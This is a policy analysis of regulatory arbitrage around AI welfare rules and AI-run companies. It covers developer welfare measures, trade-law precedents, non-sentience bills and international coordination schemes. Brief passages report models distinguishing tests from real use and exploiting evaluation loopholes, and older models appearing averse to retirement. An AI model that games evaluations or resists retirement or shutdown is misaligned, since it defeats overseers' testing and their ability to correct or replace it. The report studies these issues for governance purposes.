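
No country or US state appears to have enacted a law that protects AI systems for their own sake. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) mentions such laws only as something legislatures might pass one day. Firms therefore have no such laws to avoid by relocating, and arbitrage over model welfare is still a prediction. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) calls it "uncertain and contested" whether AI models have any interests to protect.

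### What developers do voluntarily

The best-documented measures are Anthropic's. In August 2025 the company let its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end a conversation in rare, extreme cases after attempts to redirect the user had failed. The user can start a new chat afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), so the measure does little to hinder an abusive user.

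Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added a rule for users that took effect on November 12. The rule bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward the company's models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Users may still get frustrated, argue, write dark fiction and test the models. Ending the conversation remains the main sanction, and Sood points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) that the wording doesn't mention banning anyone.

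A rule that covers only human users misses a growing share of what models do, because models increasingly work with other models. Cassel and colleagues tested how five models treated one another in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subordinate model that expressed distress and to let models leave an experiment it was running on them. The tests measured behaviour, so they can't show why it did this or whether the other models had any welfare to protect.

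Developers have also changed how they retire models. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that developers almost never delete a retired model completely, and that at least one "interviews" old models before storing them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to record each model's preferences before retirement, but did not promise to act on them.

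A company can keep a model's weights without keeping the model running. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model can be retired on one platform while still running on another. A legal duty to keep models available would have to cover these companies too.

In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that retiring AI models disrespects them, because many older Claude models seem strongly averse to it. Newer ones seem less averse, and Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, but training may only have changed how they talk about retirement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that developers could train AI systems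 to prefer servitude or to deny being sentient "whatever the truth of the matter". Developers could therefore easily satisfy a welfare rule that relied on models' statements about themselves without treating the models any better.

### Why such rules might be unusually easy to escape

The argument that firms would escape these rules by relocating has four premises. An AI system can't sue its developer or vote. Buyers get the same product however the developer treated the model, so they have no injury to complain about. The treatment takes place in training runs and on servers that outsiders can't see. And the firm can run copies anywhere. The last premise has a rough parallel in online platforms. Yew and colleagues quote Konstantinos Komaitis's prediction that burdensome British rules would make platforms move their servers to more lenient countries.

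AI systems can't vote or sue, but rules protecting them could still be enforced. Inspectors and prosecutors enforce animal cruelty laws, and a legislature could let someone sue on an AI system's behalf. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* notes that corporations and some rivers can sue even though they can't vote. The bigger problem is where the harm happens. When a medication app injures a woman from Munich, German law applies because she lives there. If a developer mistreats a model, the harm presumably happens where the model runs, so a rule based on the place of harm stops applying when the firm moves the server to another country.

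Buyers are mostly unharmed by how a company treats its AI systems, which rules out ordinary consumer lawsuits. But buyers can care about how a producer treats others, as people who pay extra for free-range eggs do. Some people also care what happens to particular models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. But they wanted to keep using something they liked, which isn't necessarily in the model's interest.

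**Hidden conduct.** How much a regulator can see depends on the requirement.

| Possible requirement | Cost to the developer | How a host state could check |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model end abusive conversations | Low | Testers try it from an ordinary account |
| Preserve retired weights | Very low | An auditor loads the stored copy |
| Keep retired models available | High, because they need chips to run on | Anyone can send a request |
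| Avoid training methods that might cause suffering | Unknown, possibly very high | Inspectors need training records and an agreed sign of suffering |

Preserving weights is so cheap that no firm would relocate to avoid a requirement to do it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storage costs about $480 a year. It is much more plausible that firms would relocate to avoid rules on training methods, which may matter most for welfare.

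A developer that keeps its weights secret controls where the copies run, so a government with influence over the developer can apply its rules to all of them. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model anywhere, and they can retrain it to tolerate abuse or write software that ignores its attempts to leave.

Under the relocation formula from the background section, a developer's gain from moving depends on what triggers the rule. Suppose a welfare rule costs a developer 8m a year and applies only to servers in the country. Moving the rented servers costs 3m. The move is lawful and the customers stay, so the developer pays no fines, loses no revenue and saves 5m in the first year. A rule tied to servers will continue to bind developers only if complying costs them less than moving.

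If the country instead makes the same rule a condition of selling there, moving the servers saves nothing, but the developer could pretend to comply. If caught, it would pay a 20m fine and lose a market worth 100m, so cheating would pay only if the chance of detection were below one in fifteen (8m ÷ 120m). A regulator could easily exceed that detection rate when checking whether a model can end a conversation, but it might not when checking for harmful training, because nobody yet knows what to look for.

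### Rules on how a product was made

Governments already restrict products because of how they were made, even when the products are no different from permitted ones. Three examples show how far an import rule on model welfare could go.

The EU banned the sale of most seal products in 2009, largely because Europeans objected to the way hunters killed the animals. Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, which the main treaty on trade in goods allows as an exception. But it ruled against the EU over the ban's exemption for Inuit hunts, which was much easier for Greenland's Inuit to use than for Canada's and was worded so vaguely that it could let in products from what were really commercial hunts. The EU changed the law in 2015.

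People usually buy access to an AI model as a service, and the WTO's treaty on services has an exception for public morals. The United States relied on it in 2005 to defend a ban on online gambling. The Appellate Body accepted the moral aim but found that the United States had not shown it applied the ban equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A country that banned foreign models on AI welfare grounds would probably lose for the same reason if it exempted its own developers.

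A government would also need evidence that its public has a real moral concern. The EU didn't have to prove that seals can suffer, because nobody seriously doubted that they can, and it had expert evidence about how they died. Whether AI systems can suffer is disputed. The Appellate Body gives governments a lot of room to define their own morals, so a sincere and widespread concern might be enough, but a government with no scientific support would look as if it were protecting its AI industry. The seal ruling also left open whether a country may act on moral concerns about conduct unconnected to its territory.

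Since March 2013 the EU has banned the sale of cosmetics if the manufacturer tested them or their ingredients on animals to meet EU cosmetics rules, wherever it did the tests. Some companies had tested ingredients on animals to sell in China and Japan. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the ban applies if a company uses the results to prove the product is safe for sale in Europe. So a company can test on animals for another market and still sell the product in Europe if its European safety file relies on other evidence. Inspectors can check much of this from the file.

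An AI version of the cosmetics rule would stop a developer from relying on the results of a forbidden method. If the method were a kind of training, the rule would be much stricter than the one for cosmetics, because the result of training is the model itself, which the developer can't leave out of the file. If the method were a kind of testing, the rule could be dangerous, because a regulator would have to refuse evidence of a model's safety if the developer had used that method to get it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, warns that core AI safety methods could be coercive or psychologically harmful to digital minds, and that limits on intrusive oversight could make AI harder to control. The EU promoted alternatives to animal tests before it completed its ban, and an AI rule would need alternatives that work as well as the methods it forbids.

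*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* suggests that a state could require every AI model sold there to meet a welfare standard, even if the model runs in another state. The case concerned a California rule that pork sold in the state must come from farms that give each mother pig at least 24 square feet of floor space. The rule survived partly because it treats Californian and out-of-state farmers alike. Congress could still override a state's welfare standard for AI.

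California's pork rule works because inspectors can measure a pig's pen, and because suppliers can keep compliant meat separate and have it certified. An equivalent rule for AI would need a standard that two auditors would apply in the same way, and proof that the model answering Californians is the one they audited. Auditors could consistently apply a rule that lets models leave abusive conversations, but not one that requires "no unnecessary suffering in training."

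All three rules rely on the seller's need for a market, so they would do little to constrain a laboratory that publishes its weights or uses a model only for its own research.

### Laws that declare AI non-sentient

The four state laws already in force deny AI systems legal personhood, but a welfare rule doesn't require personhood. As worded, these laws would still let Utah make it a crime to torment an AI model, as it can for a dog. Some newer bills reject the reason for such a rule. Under Ohio's House Bill 469, no AI system "shall be considered to possess consciousness", and Missouri's bill calls AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*.

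Suppose France required a welfare assessment for every model sold there, and Ohio had enacted its bill. A developer in Ohio could comply with both, because the bill governs how Ohio law classifies AI systems and doesn't forbid companies to treat them well. The developer's directors could defend the cost of the assessment as necessary for selling in France.

The conflict would begin when France needed Ohio's help. An Ohio agency could hardly certify that a developer had looked after a model's interests if the model had none under state law. If a customer's contract required the developer to meet the French standard, an Ohio court could probably enforce that requirement as an ordinary promise, but it could refuse to let a French guardian sue on the model's behalf. France would do better to require an independent auditor and to enforce its rule by denying noncompliant developers access to French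 customers, which Ohio can't prevent.

A non-sentience law gives a firm little extra reason to move to Ohio today, because the other states have no AI welfare rules either. If many states adopted such rules, the law would matter more, and a developer might see Ohio as the safer long-term choice because legislators there would have to repeal the declaration of non-sentience before adopting their own. None of the bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. The Regulatory Review suggests reauthorisation every ten years, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Britain took a similar approach to animals, setting up a permanent committee on sentience to advise on policy. In Utah, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the existing ban, arguing that it violates the separation of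 powers.

### A moratorium or no protection

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go much further than a welfare standard. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale before anyone understood it. He would revise the moratorium as knowledge improved, so it could end before or after 2050.

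The word "knowingly" is a weakness, because a laboratory that never investigates whether its models might be conscious can claim that it didn't know. A strict reading, however, could make the moratorium too broad. In a survey that The Regulatory Review cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. If that is enough risk to trigger the moratorium, the ban might cover most frontier training. A country that adopted it alone would be asking its developers to give up their main business. Many would leave or lose ground to foreign competitors, and the research would continue elsewhere.

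Others think protection is premature. The Regulatory Review, though critical of the non-sentience laws, says no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, and that the survey's figures don't demand precautionary rules. In *Does AI Have Rights?*, Sunstein (2026) says the answer depends on whether AI can experience emotions such as distress. If it can, he argues, it has moral rights and should be entitled to legal ones.

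Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, reply that no test can settle that question, and that society should choose not to treat AI as conscious to preserve human rights. If the law protected AI speech, for example, language models could drown out human speakers with almost unlimited text. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) had earlier argued, in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights.

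The speech example is a good reason not to give AI systems political rights, but it doesn't count against a ban on needless cruelty, which gives them no right to speak. The better objection is that one concession leads to others. Naaman and Pasquale fear that if the law accepts that a model can suffer, switching it off will start to look like killing. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that even a system with fundamental rights could be shut down, as long as the state balanced its rights against human safety and followed due process. Following due process would still be slower than switching the system off at will, and the delay could matter in an emergency.

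Hoel and Aguirre call AI personhood unjustified and disastrous, but they want developers to use neural networks with minimal capacity for consciousness, so that the question of protection is less likely to arise. This would partly satisfy Metzinger. A country could make it a condition of sale, and inspectors could check a model's design more easily than its treatment, though they would first need to agree on which designs qualify. Hoel and Aguirre think today's networks are already unlikely to be conscious. If regulators agreed, the rule would cost developers little at first and give them little reason to leave.

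## What international coordination on AI could achieve

A country can make its own standard a condition of sale, but if it is small, many firms will simply stop selling there. Several countries acting together can close more markets and share the cost of testing. Four questions help to predict whether a joint plan would stop firms from exploiting lenient rules:

1. **Consent.** Does the plan need the lenient state to agree? That state may have the most to lose by agreeing.
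2. **Leverage.** Can the members withhold something valuable, such as customers, bank accounts or chips?
3. **Checking.** Can they tell whether a company or a country complies?
4. **Staying in.** Does each member do better inside the plan than outside it, even while a lenient neighbour attracts business?

The UN's 1986 convention on ship registration failed the first two tests, while port inspection passes all four for ships that call at members' ports.

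### Agreements and forums that already exist

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified the treaty (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU did so on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member.

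The treaty's exemptions are broad. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems. For private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine prefers. The EU intends to comply through its AI Act, so the treaty adds little to what companies there already have to do.

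The treaty therefore does badly on the first two tests. Argentina helped negotiate it but hasn't signed, and China and the Marshall Islands haven't signed either. The treaty gives members no way to withhold anything from those countries, and it has no rules on who may run a company.

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has dealt more directly with AI agents in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, which countries may copy into their own law. The model law lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions (UNCITRAL, 2025). If they haven't agreed, it attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The official guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality.

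If an AI agent that usually orders 100 chairs a month for a company orders 10,000, the order counts as the company's. But under an optional article, the supplier can't rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier should have known that. Another article, similar to California's AB 316, prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a rule just because it used an automated system.

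It may be unclear who "uses" the agent of a Delaware AIC. The guide to UNCITRAL's model law lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited, and some of these could point to the owner instead of the company. Even then, the owner might not have to pay, because the model law covers attribution but leaves liability to other law, and so would not override Delaware's liability shield.

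In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider the model law, but none has to adopt it. Model laws can still spread widely. By 2024 more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, while its 2005 convention on electronic contracts was in force in only 18. Businesses everywhere benefit from knowing that a contract is valid, so states gain by copying such a law. Even a state that wants to sell charters to AI-run companies could copy it without losing anything.

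The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations (2026) described the event beforehand as a place to discuss cooperation and share best practices, so a binding agreement was never likely. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces part of the chairs' summary, which identified four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop AI and benefit from it. These gaps matter for arbitrage because a country without an AI industry may see company registrations as one of its few ways to earn money from AI.

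India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, but its commitments are voluntary.

The United States and China have made some progress in coordinating on AI. In May their leaders agreed that the two governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, although President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent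 said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Shortly before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Still, most leading AI developers are in these two countries, so if the governments ever agreed on a common safety standard for training, a developer would have few places to go to avoid it. The talks so far have covered incidents, testing and weapons, and would not affect a company that moves its registration to avoid liability.

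### Certifying countries instead of firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a plan that would put pressure on countries outside it. It would work as follows:

1. A new International AI Organization sets minimum standards. It certifies a country if the country has adopted them and can enforce them.
2. Members ban imports of goods if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified country.
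3. Members also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
4. A country must write these bans into its own law to be certified.

The last step is optional in the proposal, but it addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is usually costly, so each member hopes another will do it. If the bans are already in every member's law, punishment happens by default, and a government has to act to prevent it.

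Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its regulator doesn't. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum.

Certification could change the first version of the game between two registries, in which a lenient registry earned more whatever its rival did. Suppose members deny bank accounts and customers to companies from uncertified registries, so that a lenient registry earns only 1 whatever its rival does. A strict registry still earns 6 if its rival is strict and 2 if its rival is lenient. Each registry then does better with strict rules whatever the other does, so neither has to be persuaded to sign a treaty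 or trust the other.

Some countries would want to comply but lack the experts. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor firms for any government that asked and leave punishment to that government. Countries with leading laboratories would monitor their own, because they would not want foreign inspectors to learn trade secrets.

The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. AI now writes so much software that a rule on goods whose supply chains use AI could cover almost all goods. A German carmaker may not know which model helped write the code in the brakes it buys. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products, and a model's weights don't pass through customs. A ban on AI services and AI-run companies from uncertified countries would be narrower but more practical. It would also have to avoid the kind of discrimination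 that the WTO faulted in the EU's seal ban.

The plan also needs large markets. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start it, but warn that if a few key members left, many others could follow. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea together have enough customers to influence most AI companies. If they tried to exclude American models, however, the United States could respond with tariffs, and some members would probably give in. Such conflicts are one reason Lancieri expects fragmentation.

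Trager and colleagues argue that trade measures work, citing research which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because governments may be more willing to attach trade measures to a treaty when they already agree on its goals, and such treaties might have worked well anyway.

### Sharing inspections

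A less ambitious group could copy shipping's system of port control. Its members would agree on what to inspect, share the results, and publish a record for each registry that charters AI-run companies. A company from a registry with a bad record would face more frequent inspections. Members would also apply the "no more favourable treatment" rule from shipping to companies from outside the group.

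Inspectors could easily check some things about a company, such as whether it has the cash it claims and whether its responsible human can actually stop the agent, but checking a model is harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A group that relied only on tests before release would miss some of these capabilities, so it would also need reports of what went wrong after release.

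Members would save money by staying in. Suppose that it costs 2m to test a model properly and that ten countries each want to test 30 models. If they work separately, they spend 600m in total. If they divide the models among themselves, they spend 60m, or 6m each. A country that left would have to spend 60m alone or test fewer models. (A network of government AI institutes has run joint tests since late 2024, but can't order a company to do anything.)

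The saving depends on each country accepting the others' inspection results. Members would therefore need a right to challenge a lenient inspector's results, as EU data protection authorities have under the one-stop shop.

### A human behind every company

Anti-money-laundering rules may be the quickest way to act against companies for which no person is accountable. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of about 40 members. The FATF assesses each country and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst. Banks check customers from listed countries more carefully or refuse them. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. If that is even roughly right, few small countries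 could earn enough from registration fees to make up for the loss.

Under the existing standards, a bank that opens an account for a company must try to identify a human being behind it. It first looks for anyone who ultimately owns a controlling share. If it finds nobody, or doubts that the owner is in charge, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If that fails too, it identifies the senior manager.

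A Delaware AIC would normally pass at the first stage, because a person usually owns the Delaware company that owns it. An Argentine non-human corporation without shareholders might fail at all three stages, because it has no owner, an AI agent controls it, and its senior manager is not human. The person who guarantees its debts might not control anything. A bank that can't complete these checks is supposed to refuse the account, so the current standards may already exclude the companies that worry Hoel and Aguirre most. But banks may not apply the standards that way, and might open the account once they have the guarantor's name.

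The FATF could remove the doubt by stating that an AI agent never counts as the senior manager and that the named human must be able to see the accounts and suspend the agent. That would partly provide the real human control that Hoel and Aguirre want. The A-corp proposal in *How to Count AIs* (2026) is less demanding, since it requires only that an AI system's acts can be traced to human owners. This would be enough for a bank that wants to know who profits, but a regulator that wants someone in charge would need more.

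People who rent out their names are a difficulty. Before opening an account, a bank could ask the named person to cancel a trial payment that the agent had ordered. A paid stand-in could pass this test by following instructions, but would at least be able to stop the agent if a court ordered it. A public registry would show whether the same person was responsible for 400 companies.

Experience with ordinary shell companies suggests that if a group of countries threatened the Marshall Islands over anonymous AI-run companies but ignored American ones, the main effect would be to move the business to the United States. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in about 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents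 at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The havens had faced pressure from the FATF's larger members, which had been slower to apply the same standards at home. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their owners to the federal government.

A company cut off from banks can still use cryptocurrency. The FATF's standards have covered cryptocurrency exchanges since 2019, but an AI agent can hold and send money from its own digital wallet without using an exchange. That may be enough for a criminal business, though an ordinary one, such as a company that sells bookkeeping to dentists, would find it difficult to operate this way.

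### Chips and cloud computing

A few countries control the supply of the most advanced AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. These countries could refuse to supply a state that lets developers ignore basic safety rules, and they would not need that state's consent to do so.

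Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 such chips. Operators would have to account for every chip they buy, refuse unlicensed AI firms, and report customers who train frontier models. These rules could reach a developer that rents computers in a lenient country, because the chips are physical objects and a large data centre is hard to hide. Suppliers would also have to agree not to undercut one another, or a country refused by one could buy from another.

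The fourth test is the difficult one here, because each supplier loses sales by taking part. The United States restricted exports of leading chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China some of the restricted chips in return for a share of the revenue. American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling chips to China, and China is developing its own.

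Chip controls would have almost no effect on where an AI-run company registers. A single server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. An owner could therefore run a downloaded model with less than 1% of the number of chips at which a data centre would need a licence.

### How a minimum tax works without the haven's consent

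Governments have already found a way to make one kind of leniency, low corporate taxes, less useful. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. A tax haven can keep its low rate, but another country may then collect the difference as a top-up tax.

Suppose that a German group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 3%:

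tax in the haven = 3% × €100m = €3m

top-up tax in Germany = (15% − 3%) × €100m = €12m

The group pays €15 million in total, the same as if the haven's rate were 15%. (The real rules exempt a small amount of profit based on staff costs and physical assets. If these came to €60 million and the exemption was 5% of that, the top-up would fall to €11.64 million.)

If Germany decided not to collect the €12 million, a backstop rule would let other countries where the group operates collect it instead. They would divide it according to each country's share of the group's employees and physical assets. The haven can also claim the money first by adopting its own top-up tax. It has little reason not to, because such groups pay the €12 million somewhere anyway, so its low rate no longer helps to attract them. Bermuda, which previously had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups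 in 2025.

The tax does well on all four tests. It works without the haven's consent, tax authorities can see the group's accounts, and members gain revenue by taking part. Members also don't have to withhold anything, because they can tax the part of the group within their reach. But governments still compete for investors, and some now do so with subsidies instead of low rates. Vietnam, for example, has set up a fund to support investors affected by the tax.

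The bigger setback came when the United States objected to other countries taxing the low-taxed profits of American groups. Congress considered a retaliatory tax in 2025 and dropped it after the G7 countries promised a compromise. In January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to exempt groups with American headquarters from the parent-country top-up and the backstop, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. These groups must still pay any top-up tax that a haven itself charges.

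The exemption matters because the American rules let a group average its foreign taxes across countries. Suppose that an American group earns $100 million in the same haven and another $100 million in a country with a 25% rate. It pays $28 million in foreign tax. The United States charges about 12.6% on the $200 million and gives credit for 90% of the foreign tax:

US tax = 12.6% × $200m − 90% × $28m = $25.2m − $25.2m = 0

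In this simplified example, the American group pays $3 million on its profits in the haven, while a German group with the same profits there would pay the equivalent of $15 million. A haven without its own top-up tax can compete for American groups again, and one that has adopted a top-up tax has a reason to repeal it.

**A top-up for AI-run companies.** Countries could apply the same idea to the money that AI-run companies must have available to compensate victims. Suppose a group of countries wants every such company to have 500,000 available, and a lenient registry requires only 50,000. Before selling in any of those countries, a company from that registry would have to provide insurance or a deposit for the missing 450,000. The registry would be free to keep or raise its requirement, but a low one would no longer save the company money. The countries would have to accept a single deposit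 covering the whole group. If ten countries each demanded one, the company would have to find 4.5m, and foreign companies could fairly complain of discrimination.

A top-up modelled on the global minimum tax would work for capital and insurance because they are amounts of money, but a country can't measure how much supervision a foreign registry has left out and supply the difference. The minimum tax also applies only to groups with revenue of at least €750 million. AI-run companies could be small and numerous, so a top-up for them would need a much lower threshold. Since Delaware may become the main home of such companies, the United States could demand an exemption for them, as it did for its multinationals.

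### Recognising one another's rules

Countries that can't agree on common rules may still agree to accept each other's. Under mutual recognition, a company permitted to operate in one country can operate in the others without applying again.

Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, the sandbox committee could make agreements that let Delaware's AICs operate elsewhere, including abroad, and could recognise firms authorised elsewhere as participants in Delaware's own sandbox. The clause allowing this sets no minimum standard for the other country. A majority of the committee's voting members could approve an agreement, and the draft's sandbox rules exempt such decisions from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act.

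If several jurisdictions recognise one another's registrations without agreeing on a minimum standard, a founder can register wherever the requirements are weakest. Suppose Delaware requires capital of 500,000, a second jurisdiction 300,000 and a third 50,000. A company could register in the third with 50,000 and operate in all three. Delaware would then have a reason to lower its own requirement, because it would be losing fees to the third without being any safer. If the agreement covered only jurisdictions that require at least 300,000, the third would have to raise its requirement to take part.

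Recognizing another country's rules can raise standards when those rules must meet a minimum. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers equivalent to its own. Japan adopted extra rules for Europeans' data to obtain that status in 2019. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Recognition is safer if a court or regulator can withdraw it, although withdrawal disrupts the firms that rely on it.

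For AI, governments would first have to work out which of their rules correspond. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of these jurisdictions regulate the same four subjects in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define which AI models they cover. Fifteen use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces, while only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. A model could therefore count as general-purpose in one country and fall outside the rules of another, so the second country would have no approval to recognise. Company charters should be easier to match, because a regulator can compare capital requirements and ownership checks directly.

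### The case against harmonising early

Nobody yet knows which rules for AI-run companies work best. Suppose five countries each try a different liability rule, and each rule has an independent 30% chance of working well. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, compared with 30% if all five adopt the same rule. But the countries benefit from this variety only if they can tell which rule works and are willing to copy it, and Delaware's secrecy rules would make it harder to tell.

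A common rule can also spread a mistake. Roberta Romano, who defended competition between US states for corporate charters, later made this argument about banking. International rules had let banks hold little capital against highly rated mortgage securities, which encouraged banks in many countries to buy them. When the securities lost value in 2007 and 2008, those banks all got into trouble at the same time.

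AI rules could become outdated even faster. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations. The threshold in EU law is ten times higher, and the one in New York law is a hundred times higher. A treaty that had fixed the 2023 figure would now cover many models that New York law doesn't class as frontier models, and changing the figure might need the consent of every member. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to adjust it over time. The risk would be greater for a treaty on the status of AI systems themselves. Governments would find it hard to reverse a declaration that AI systems can never have interests, or a decision to give them rights, if later evidence contradicted it.

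Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. If governments wait, AI-run companies that already depend on a lenient charter will also lobby to keep it, and so will the registry that earns fees from them.

Governments should therefore probably harmonise some rules much earlier than others. A rule that every company must have an identifiable human behind it will probably still make sense in five years, and it makes experiments with other rules easier to study. A common format for reporting incidents would have the same advantages. The size of the liability shield and the details of model testing are better suited to experiment, as long as every government meets a minimum standard that protects people who never chose to deal with the company. Any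 common limit for AI should have a review date, since even the 14-day limit on embryo research came under pressure once scientists could exceed it.

The table ranks the options by how much they could reduce arbitrage and how likely governments are to adopt them, with the most promising first. The rankings are judgements, and the order of the middle options is uncertain.

| Option | Lenient state's consent | What members can withhold | Can they check? | Do members gain? | Feasibility | Effect on arbitrage |
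|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable human behind each company | Not needed | Bank accounts | Partly, because of stand-ins | Yes | Fairly high | High for anonymous companies, none for models |
| Top-up of capital or insurance | Not needed | Customers | Yes | Yes, if victims are local | Medium | High for undercapitalised companies |
| Shared inspections | Not needed | Customers | Companies yes, models partly | Yes, lower testing costs | Medium | Medium |
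| Mutual recognition with a minimum | Needed from each partner | Recognition | Partly | Yes | Medium | Medium, but harmful without the minimum |
| Chip and cloud controls | Not needed | Chips and computing | Mostly, despite smuggling | Suppliers lose sales | Medium | High for frontier training, almost none for charters |
| Certification of countries | Not needed | Trade and chips | Hard for goods made with AI | Yes, if large markets join | Low | High |
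| UNCITRAL model law | Needed | Nothing | Yes | Yes, more certain contracts | High | Low |
| Council of Europe treaty | Needed | Nothing | Weakly | Little | Medium | Low |
| UN dialogue, summits and US–China talks | Needed | Almost nothing | Hardly | A little, from shared information | Already under way | Low for now |
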